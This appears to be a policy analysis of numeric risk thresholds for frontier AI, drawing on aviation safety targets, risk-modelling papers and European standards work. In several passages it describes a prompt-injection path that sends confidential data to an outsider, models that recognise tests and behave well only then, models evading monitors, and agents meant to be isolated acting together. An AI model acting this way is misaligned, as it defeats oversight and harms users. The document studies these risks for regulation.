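The method fails most easily when someone overlooks a scenario. If each of the ten developers overlooks a scenario that has a 10⁻⁴ chance of happening each year, together these add 10⁻³ a year, ten times the total allowed, and every assessment still looks compliant. Some scenarios may not belong to any single developer. For example, an attacker could use one company's model to find a weakness in a power grid and another's to write the code that exploits it.

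The probability of at least one catastrophe can never exceed the sum of the scenarios' separate probabilities, even if the scenarios are linked. But the estimate for each scenario can be too low if its safeguards can fail together. Suppose there is one serious attempt a year, and a developer relies on two safeguards that each miss one attempt in 1,000. If the safeguards are independent, the probability of harm is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, exactly the limit. However, some attempts that defeat the first safeguard may automatically defeat the second, and an attacker would look for these. If they make up 1 per cent of the attempts that defeat the first, they alone contribute 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, ten times the limit.

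| Situation (invented figures) | Expected catastrophes per year | Multiple of the total allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred scenarios, all exactly at the limit | 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| Thirty developers, with the limit for each scenario unchanged | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| A shared weakness raises every scenario to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10 |
| Each developer misses one scenario of 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 11 |

The authority could avoid part of this problem by limiting each developer's total risk instead of the risk from each scenario. American regulators made a similar change for rocket launches. They had allowed a risk of 30 × 10⁻⁶ from each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these limits with a single limit of 10⁻⁴ for all three combined, which left the total about the same. With a combined limit, developers gain nothing by dividing one danger into several entries. They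 would still have to find every danger and add up the risks, which Ziosi and her co-authors consider an unsolved problem for frontier AI. Some harms, such as discrimination, may not fit on the same scale as deaths.

### The case for a public authority

Koessler and her co-authors call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. Part of the reason is that AI can harm people who never chose to take the risk. Airline passengers choose to fly and can at least find out how safe flying is, but a person killed in an attack that a chatbot made possible may never have used one, and may live in a country where the chatbot's developer has no office. Consent is one accepted basis for taking risks, but a developer could not ask everyone its models might affect.

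Another reason is that developers have a conflict of interest. A developer earns revenue from releasing a model, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. After spending heavily on training, the developer has a strong incentive to accept whatever risk its assessors find. A limit set in advance makes that harder, especially if the developer can't change it later.

The choice also involves values on which engineers have no special authority. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that people may tolerate different risks depending on whether the authority counts lives lost or effects on quality of life. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites a similar point from Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, that one person disabled for a year may harm society more than 365 people each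 disabled for a day. An assessor who only adds up the lost days treats the two cases as equal, which is itself a value judgment.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes that representative government should decide how society manages frontier risks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) would have the American government set binding standards of adequacy on a fixed cycle and accredit private verifiers to check compliance. In the proposal's final phase, the government would also assign a verifier for each type of risk. This would remove the incentive created when developers hire their own auditors, as they do under the Illinois law.

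A government might still choose badly. Governments have conflicts of interest too, because they want economic growth, tax revenue and military advantage, and a legislature could legitimately approve a lax limit. Public consultation would help, and American nuclear regulators used it when they set their safety goals in the early 1980s. Even a poorly chosen public limit would have an advantage over a private one, because outsiders could see it and argue for a better figure.

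### Objections to setting one now

#### False precision

Ziosi and her co-authors warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and appear more exact than it is. Estimates of extinction risk show how serious this could be. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that attributes about 10 percentage points of extinction risk by 2100 to advanced AI. One of the paper's own illustrative scenarios, loosely based on the views of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, has a probability of at most about 0.01 per cent. If both figures are spread evenly over eighty years, they come to:

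0.1 ÷ 80 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻³ per year

0.0001 ÷ 80 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year

The first is about thirteen times the invented limit of 10⁻⁴, and the second is about one-eightieth of it. An assessor could approve or reject the same technology depending on whose opinion went into the calculation. Developers would also have a reason to prefer assessors who give low estimates.

This objection is strong against using such numbers as a pass mark but weaker against stating a limit, because a company that releases a model accepts some probability of harm whether or not anyone writes it down. Koessler and her co-authors likewise point out that companies already make the value judgements involved implicitly. A stated limit would show how much the estimates differ and whether the difference affects the decision, though it would not improve the estimates themselves.

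#### No power to refuse

The FAA can enforce its target by refusing a certificate. The state laws on frontier AI rely mainly on disclosure and audits. A numeric limit added to them would have little force unless a regulator could stop a model that exceeded it.

Anthropic and OpenAI proposed different answers in 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), Anthropic wants FAA-style testing in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block deployments. A government with the power to block would still need a standard for failure. A regulator would also need people who could challenge a developer's estimates. The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter thought Europe had too few and supported increasing the AI safety unit to 100 staff.

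#### Pace of change

The EU's compute threshold shows how quickly a number can become outdated. It covered a handful of models when the AI Act passed, but the Code's chairs cite estimates that hundreds will exceed it within a few years. They recommended reviewing their chapter about every two years, whereas the FAA's guidance has gone decades between revisions.

A limit on harm should stay valid longer than a limit on computing power, because 1,000 deaths are equally serious whatever kind of model contributed to them. Koessler and her co-authors argue that risk thresholds also let developers find better safeguards, since the regulator doesn't have to prescribe any. But the list of scenarios and each developer's share would need frequent revision, and an authority that published them in binding law might struggle to keep them current.

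#### Competition between countries

A strict limit could delay one country's developers while a rival continued. Gan modelled this conflict using the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. Development could then take at most thirty months, with eighteen at full speed and twelve of permitted delay. Without further safety research, the most capable model's risk would be 57 times a cap close to 1 per cent a month. Bringing it below the cap would take at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety.

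If safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, the same work would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to relax the cap or give up the lead. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a government could not know beforehand whether it could keep both the cap and the lead. Gan's model also represents the rival only as a fixed deadline. A real rival might agree to a similar limit or use the pause to spend more on its own research.

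Countries have sometimes studied how much risk their people should bear even while competing with each other. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* notes that Starr developed his methods during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a country could regulate its power stations strictly without slowing its weapons programme, whereas the same AI model may serve both commercial and military purposes.

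A single U.S. state could act first. Existing state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, so a limit in California would affect nearly every major company. If several states set different limits, developers would face the kind of duplication that aircraft manufacturers complained about when American and European rules diverged. Developers would probably ask Congress to override the state limits, and Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that Congress should not do so without strong federal requirements to replace them.

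### Using the number to set capability thresholds

Koessler and her co-authors propose a compromise that uses the risk threshold mostly to set capability thresholds. The regulator or company first defines the acceptable risk. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. That level becomes the capability threshold, and evaluators test models against it. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals in a similar way, to help decide which requirements to impose on power plants.

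Suppose the limit for one biological scenario is 10⁻⁶ a year. Analysts estimate a risk of 10⁻⁷ if a model can only explain textbook material, 10⁻⁶ if it can correct a novice's laboratory mistakes, and 10⁻⁵ if it can plan the whole project (these figures are invented). The developer would then add safeguards before a model could correct laboratory mistakes. Evaluators would test for that skill instead of calculating a new probability for every model. If the estimates were ten times too low, this threshold would be one step too high, so a cautious authority would set it at textbook explanations.

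Linking thresholds to risk would also make them comparable across different dangers. Otherwise, a company might unknowingly require safeguards against cyberattacks at an estimated risk of 10⁻⁷ but against biological attacks only at 10⁻⁴. When conditions changed, for example because a new vaccine reduced the likely deaths, analysts would have a reason to move the threshold and a way to work out how far.

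The number would inform these decisions without determining them, much as a calculated 10⁻⁹ does in aviation. But the FAA uses its judgement mainly to demand evidence beyond the number, whereas Koessler and her co-authors would also let a company keep a capability threshold that appears to allow too much risk, if the model's benefits are substantial or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. A developer under commercial pressure could nearly always make one of those arguments. Koessler and her co-authors suggest that exceeding a risk threshold could instead trigger a notice to the regulator, who might have the power to veto the decision. A veto would give the final judgement about an uncertain estimate to someone who does not profit from the release.

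## Whether methods exist to show that an AI system meets a target

A regulator that limited one biological scenario to 10⁻⁶ a year would still need a way to check whether a developer had met the limit. Aircraft manufacturers can attempt this for hardware because they have a list of functions and the ways each can fail, failure rates for the parts, evidence that the safeguards are independent, and tests under conditions that match those in service. Researchers are looking for a substitute for each of these in frontier AI, and have had the most success with failures that happen often enough to count.

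### Listing what could go wrong

An aircraft's elevator has one function, so engineers can work through the ways it might fail. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed set of functions. The same model may write software, summarise medical records and operate a web browser, and people find new uses for it after release.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the system's characteristics instead of its functions. It adapts a method that nuclear engineers use to estimate how likely a chain of failures is to damage a reactor core. Its taxonomy has four broad categories: what the system can do, what it knows about dangerous subjects, what it has access to, and which parts of society or nature it could harm.

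For each characteristic, assessors hold the others fixed and imagine that this one has reached the highest level plausible for the system, such as expert knowledge of biochemistry. They then consider harm from what the system does well and from what it does badly. A model that plans skilfully but misjudges side effects could cause harm in both ways at once.

For each hazard, assessors trace a path from the system to the harm. In one example, an attacker plants a document in the collection from which an AI system retrieves information. The system later finds the document while answering a routine question, and follows an instruction hidden in it to send confidential data to an outsider. Assessors can also work backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. They then multiply the probabilities of the steps, each of which assumes that the previous one has happened:

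P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it) × P(misuse causes harm)

Multiplying invented values of 0.5, 10⁻² and 10⁻² gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. The calculation is similar to the one for the two elevator channels, but here the inputs are mostly judgements. If assessors were wrong by a factor of ten at each of the three steps, the result could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands to avoid false precision. They define six levels of severity, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and nine levels of likelihood, the lowest of which covers probabilities below one in 10¹². A table assigns each combination a risk level from 0 to 9. The FAA's scale sets an allowed probability for each severity class, but Wisakanto and colleagues don't define which risk levels are acceptable, so users must get acceptance criteria from elsewhere.

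The overall result is the highest risk level the assessors gave to any scenario. A hundred scenarios at that level therefore produce the same overall result as one, even though their combined probability could be almost a hundred times higher. The framework also provides a count of scenarios at each level, which would let a regulator notice the difference.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way in which AI could cause harm. They prefer broad coverage to detailed analysis of a few familiar dangers, and call this "a mediocre answer to the right question". In 2025 their tool was a spreadsheet in initial user testing, and expert reviewers had asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before an assessment. The researchers had not yet shown that different teams using the tool would reach similar results for the same model.

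### Estimating an attack instead of a component

Engineers estimate the failure rate of an elevator channel from records of similar motors, circuits and connectors. Wisakanto and colleagues explain why this approach does not work for AI. An assessor can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network has no parts that researchers can separate in this way. Its behaviour may also change with retraining or a new release. Unlike an elevator channel, it may find ways of meeting its objectives that nobody anticipated, including ways around its monitor.

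One alternative is to estimate the steps of an attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Most of the core team worked at SaferAI, a research organisation that also produced a companion paper on the general approach, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Their measure is the expected economic damage per year:

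expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Small increases in all four factors can add up to a large one. The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
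| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $60 million |

Murray and colleagues estimated each attack's probability of success by dividing it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They assumed an attacker has to succeed at every step in the model. They estimated the starting values from incident data and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model.

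They then linked the values to AI systems' results on two tests. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities. Experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete tasks up to a given difficulty. A developer can therefore test a new model and look up the corresponding risk without asking the experts again.

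Collecting the estimates took a lot of work. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, which involved ransomware attacks on small companies. Each specialist had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty, which made 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model to play five experts.

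In the models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and decreased it for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages, so part of the decrease may come from the procedure.

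In the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts' probability estimates differed by only 6 per cent on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower than the human experts'. Because the formula multiplies its three quantities together, the total would fall to 0.3³, or less than 3 per cent of the human figure, if all three were 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in fact sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

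Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They left out defenders' responses and assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI system, reasoning that determined people can get around most current safeguards. Their calculation therefore gives the same risk for a model with excellent safeguards as for one with none, but a developer could add the probability that attackers obtain that access as another factor.

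Expected damage is also a poor unit for a limit on catastrophe, because $20 million a year could mean a hundred attacks costing $200,000 each or a 1-in-1,000 chance of one attack costing $20 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, and that experts find such extreme cases hard to estimate. Their results are more useful for comparing risks, for example to decide which stage of an attack defenders should work on first.

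### Testing at the scale of use

Developers can measure the rate of behaviour that testers can observe directly. If a regulator limited a harmful behaviour to 10⁻⁶ per task, a developer would need about three million representative, independent tasks without a failure to support that limit with 95 per cent confidence, by the same statistical rule as for software. If each task took a minute, a thousand copies of the model could finish them in about 50 hours.

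This is feasible for harms that a computer can recognise and that society can put right afterwards. For example, a customer service model might occasionally reveal another customer's address. At a rate of 10⁻⁶ per task, a company running ten million tasks a year would expect ten leaks, and could correct and compensate for each.

A catastrophe needs a far lower limit, because one failure may be enough and a popular model handles billions of queries a day. If a single model with a billion tasks a day could use the whole of the invented limit of 10⁻⁴ catastrophes a year, the limit per task would be:

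10⁻⁴ ÷ (3.65 × 10¹¹ tasks) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁶

No feasible amount of testing could show that an AI system meets such a target. If the regulator counted only requests about dangerous subjects, testers would need fewer tasks, but they would have to make assumptions about who makes such requests and how often. Testers also cannot let the catastrophe happen, so they have to count a warning sign instead, such as usable instructions for making a toxin, and estimate separately how often it would lead to deaths.

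*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test. A language model may answer the same query differently each time, so it may refuse a query once but comply on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They studied how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of different queries increases.

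An invented example shows the pattern they found.

| Number of different queries | Highest elicitation probability among them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ |

Here the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries. A tester who took one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but the worst of 100,000 queries would succeed one time in ten. If p(n) is the highest probability to expect among n queries, the general relation is:

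−log p(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

The constants C and k differ between models and behaviours. Jones and colleagues estimated them from the ten highest probabilities in the small test, then extended the curve to larger numbers.

They tried this on 2024 versions of Claude, using requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. Forecasts from a simpler statistical method were too low 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates matter more for safety than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

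A tenfold error is larger than the factor of three that the FAA usually tolerates, but a developer could still learn from such a forecast that failures will eventually follow a clean test result. Small probabilities also add up over many queries. If each of a million queries had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be about 63 per cent.

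For most of these results, Jones and colleagues saved computing time by measuring how likely the model was to produce one particular sentence or keyword, rather than whether its answer would help someone make the substance. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete answers and searched them for keywords. Their forecasts of when the worst query would succeed more often than not were correct 75 per cent of the time. They tested forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion a day is a millionfold increase.

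### Attackers and models that recognise tests

Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries came from the same source as the queries the model would receive in use, and they did not study attackers who adapt their questions to the model's answers. Aviation regulators could leave sabotage out of the one-in-a-billion figure and deal with it separately, but deliberate misuse is among the main ways frontier AI might lead to a catastrophe.

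A measured failure rate is a poor guide to how often a model's safeguards will fail if people search for queries that defeat them. Suppose that one query in a million reliably gets past the safeguards. A user who chose queries at random would succeed with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per query. An attacker could try variations until one worked and then publish it, and everyone who copied it would succeed every time. Once the developer learned of that query, it could block it, and the rate would change again. A motor's failure rate is more stable because no one gains by finding the conditions in which the motor fails.

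The model itself can also make a test unrepresentative. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that testers increasingly struggle with models that detect and adapt to test scenarios. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 real tasks but recognises 99.99 per cent of tests and behaves well in them. In three million tests, it would treat only 300 as real:

300 × 10⁻³ = 0.3 expected failures

The chance of seeing no failures would be 74 per cent, even though the true rate was a thousand times the limit of 10⁻⁶. Running more tests of the same kind would help very little. The developer would have to make the tests much harder to distinguish from real work, or find evidence that does not depend on the model's behaviour in situations it identifies as likely tests. Engineers testing an elevator channel do not have this problem, because the hardware cannot detect whether it is on a test rig or in flight.

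### Safeguards that fail together

A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add a separate program, called a classifier, that blocks harmful answers. The two may not fail independently, because both may have been trained on the same examples of attacks, or the classifier may be a smaller version of the model it checks. An unusual phrasing could then defeat both, much as hard inputs caused separately written programs to fail together in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

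Developers can at least measure this dependence for known attacks. Suppose testers make 100,000 attempts (all the figures are invented). The model's own refusals fail in 200 of them, a rate of 2 × 10⁻³. The classifier misses 1 per cent of harmful answers overall, but it misses 50 of these 200:

| Assumption | Calculation | Attempts that defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards fail independently | 2 × 10⁻³ × 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
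| Measured joint failures | 50 ÷ 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The measured rate is 25 times higher. AI developers can make this kind of measurement more easily than aircraft engineers, because computers can make the 100,000 attempts in a few days, while engineers would need billions of flight hours to observe enough joint failures of two channels. But the result applies only to attacks that the testers thought of, and it would be out of date as soon as someone discovered a different kind.

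AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, may not be independent of one another either. In August 2026 METR reported on an incident in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had acted together. If agents can influence each other, a developer needs further evidence before counting one as an independent check on another, and a thousand agents running side by side may not provide a thousand independent test results.

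Murray and colleagues account for dependence between the steps of an attack by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did. This is better than multiplying unrelated averages, but the answers are still estimates. In SAE's common-cause analyses, engineers go further and inspect the design itself for anything that could make several parts fail together. A comparable review of an AI system could look for shared training data, shared base models and staff who can switch off several safeguards at once. It would find some common causes without any calculation, but researchers cannot yet inspect a neural network thoroughly enough to rule out others.

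### Combining the evidence in a safety case

None of these methods covers everything a regulator would want to know, so a developer would have to combine them. One way to do this is with a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough for use in a particular context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but the debate about applying them to frontier AI is at an early stage.

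For the biological scenario, the main claim might be that releasing the model raises the yearly probability of an attack by no more than 10⁻⁶. The developer could argue that the model cannot correct a novice's laboratory mistakes, that its safeguards would stop most people from using this ability even if the model had it, and that staff would notice repeated attempts. Each argument would need its own evidence, such as a trial with novices, tests that try to bypass the safeguards, and a record of how quickly staff respond to test alerts.

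Writing out the argument exposes assumptions that people might overlook. If Boeing's battery assessment had listed the one-cell assumption as a separate claim supported by a single nail test, a reviewer might have asked for better evidence.

Wisakanto and colleagues see two weaknesses in safety cases for advanced AI. A developer may define the context of use so narrowly that the argument leaves out important dangers, and one false claim can invalidate the whole argument. If a case depends on ten separate assumptions and assessors are 95 per cent confident in each, their confidence that all ten are true is:

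0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent

The chance that the argument is wrong can also add more risk than the calculated risk. Suppose the calculated probability is 10⁻⁷ a year, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the true probability is 10⁻³ a year. That chance of error alone contributes 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ a year, ten times the limit. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about simulated testing of aircraft software. To claim a very low probability, the developer needs very strong evidence that the argument is sound, and more test results from the same setup will not provide it.

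A safety case does not need a number. Wisakanto and colleagues describe arguments from inability, in which the developer shows that a system lacks an ability the harm requires. These arguments work well while models are clearly too weak, though failing to draw out an ability does not prove its absence. As models improve, developers must rely more on safeguards, which again raises the problems of determined attackers and shared weaknesses. Published work is still largely about how to build safety-case arguments. The SaferAI methodology paper, for instance, cites an example safety case for safeguards against misuse and a proposal for safety cases about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

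### Who is writing the standards

The committee with the clearest link to law is JTC 21, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, JTC 21's harmonised standards turn the AI Act's requirements into technical specifications and help providers show that they comply. A provider is a company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name.

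JTC 21's draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is the closest European counterpart to ARP4761. Under the May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the provider identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of harm, reduces the risks, and judges whether each remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also evaluate the remaining risks together, which the FAA does not require for aircraft systems.

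The European draft standard requires each provider to set objective criteria for the acceptable risk of its own product but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two providers could therefore follow the standard faithfully and accept very different risks. SAE does not set a target either, but engineers who use its standards can take theirs from the FAA.

The draft also fits frontier models poorly. It follows product-safety practice and starts from a system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. This works for a program that sorts job applications, but a general-purpose model has too many purposes to analyse individually. The Commission describes the current harmonised standards as covering high-risk AI systems, whereas the separate Code of Practice covers large-scale risks from the most advanced models.

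The work has taken longer than European authorities wanted, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed it up. If the public enquiry on a standard has a positive result, they can skip the final vote and leave comments for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the trade union confederation, reports that the committee finished an earlier draft of the risk management standard in December and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry. In Germany the enquiry runs until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), so the text may still change.

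Two related documents cover other parts of the process. CEN-CENELEC's draft *prEN 18229-1* deals with logging, transparency and human oversight. EN 18286, a standard on quality management, is further ahead, with its formal vote closed in June 2026 and publication planned for 4 August, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Quality management can show that a company has orderly procedures for testing and correcting its products, but not how often a product fails.

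In 2023, the joint ISO and IEC committee SC 42 published ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, and ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems. NIST, the American standards institute, has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Wisakanto and colleagues consider all three valuable but find that they focus on a company's processes, tend to defer to the company's own priorities, and do not quantify risk. Frontier developers do use them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 42001 among the standards that inform the company's approach to frontier risks.

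Like SAE's S-18 committee, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, brings together the companies with the most direct knowledge of the technology. But it is an industry association, and no regulator has recognized its documents as the FAA recognizes SAE's. A regulator that wanted to use the Forum's methods would have to examine them independently, especially where they affect how much evidence a release requires.

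### Assurance matched to severity

An AI authority could begin with development assurance, as aviation did for software, and require more checking where the possible harm is more severe. The developer's own tests might be enough for a model that could contribute only to minor harm. If a model could contribute to a catastrophe, the authority could require independent testers, a review of shared weaknesses, written reasons for every important assumption, and proof that staff can withdraw the model quickly.

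The strongest reason for this approach is that developers could comply with it now. A regulator can check whether independent testers attacked the safeguards, but cannot verify a probability of 10⁻⁶ a year. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that assessors often fail to document their assumptions and that outside auditors struggle to get enough access to the systems they examine. A regulator could correct both faults by requiring the documentation and the access, without settling any argument about probability.

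Wisakanto and colleagues offer assessments of different depth. The simplest covers only broad groups of characteristics, and the most thorough also examines how characteristics interact and how harm spreads through society. However, the organisation chooses the depth, partly according to its time and expertise. An aircraft manufacturer cannot choose Level C for software whose failure could destroy the aeroplane just because Level A would be too expensive. A similar rule for AI would require the authority to set the depth of the assessment according to the severity of the possible harm.

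Frontier AI lacks the service record that supports development assurance in aviation. Airlines have flown aeroplanes with software developed under DO-178 for decades, and investigators have examined the accidents, whereas AI developers may replace a model within months, before rare failures have time to appear. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for repeated successes, ten earlier models without a catastrophe would justify about 92 per cent confidence in the next one only if the models were similar and each had been in use long enough to reveal its faults, and frontier models meet neither condition well.

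Supporters could reply that aviation's software committees also had to start before they had a long record, and that an AI record could grow quickly because models answer billions of queries a day. Developers could soon learn whether models that had passed more checks leaked less private data or gave fewer dangerous answers, and could then drop checks that made no difference. This evidence would be useful, but it would come from frequent, minor failures. A check that reduces those might do nothing against a determined attacker or a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test.

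Aviation is more cautious where it lacks experience, as in the draft standard that limits learned components to Level C. An AI authority could likewise limit what new models may control and who may use their most dangerous abilities. These limits would be harder to enforce than in an aeroplane, where engineers decide which equipment can act on a component's output. A chatbot's developer cannot control what people do with the chatbot's answers, and a developer that publishes the model itself can no longer withdraw it or restore safeguards that someone has removed.
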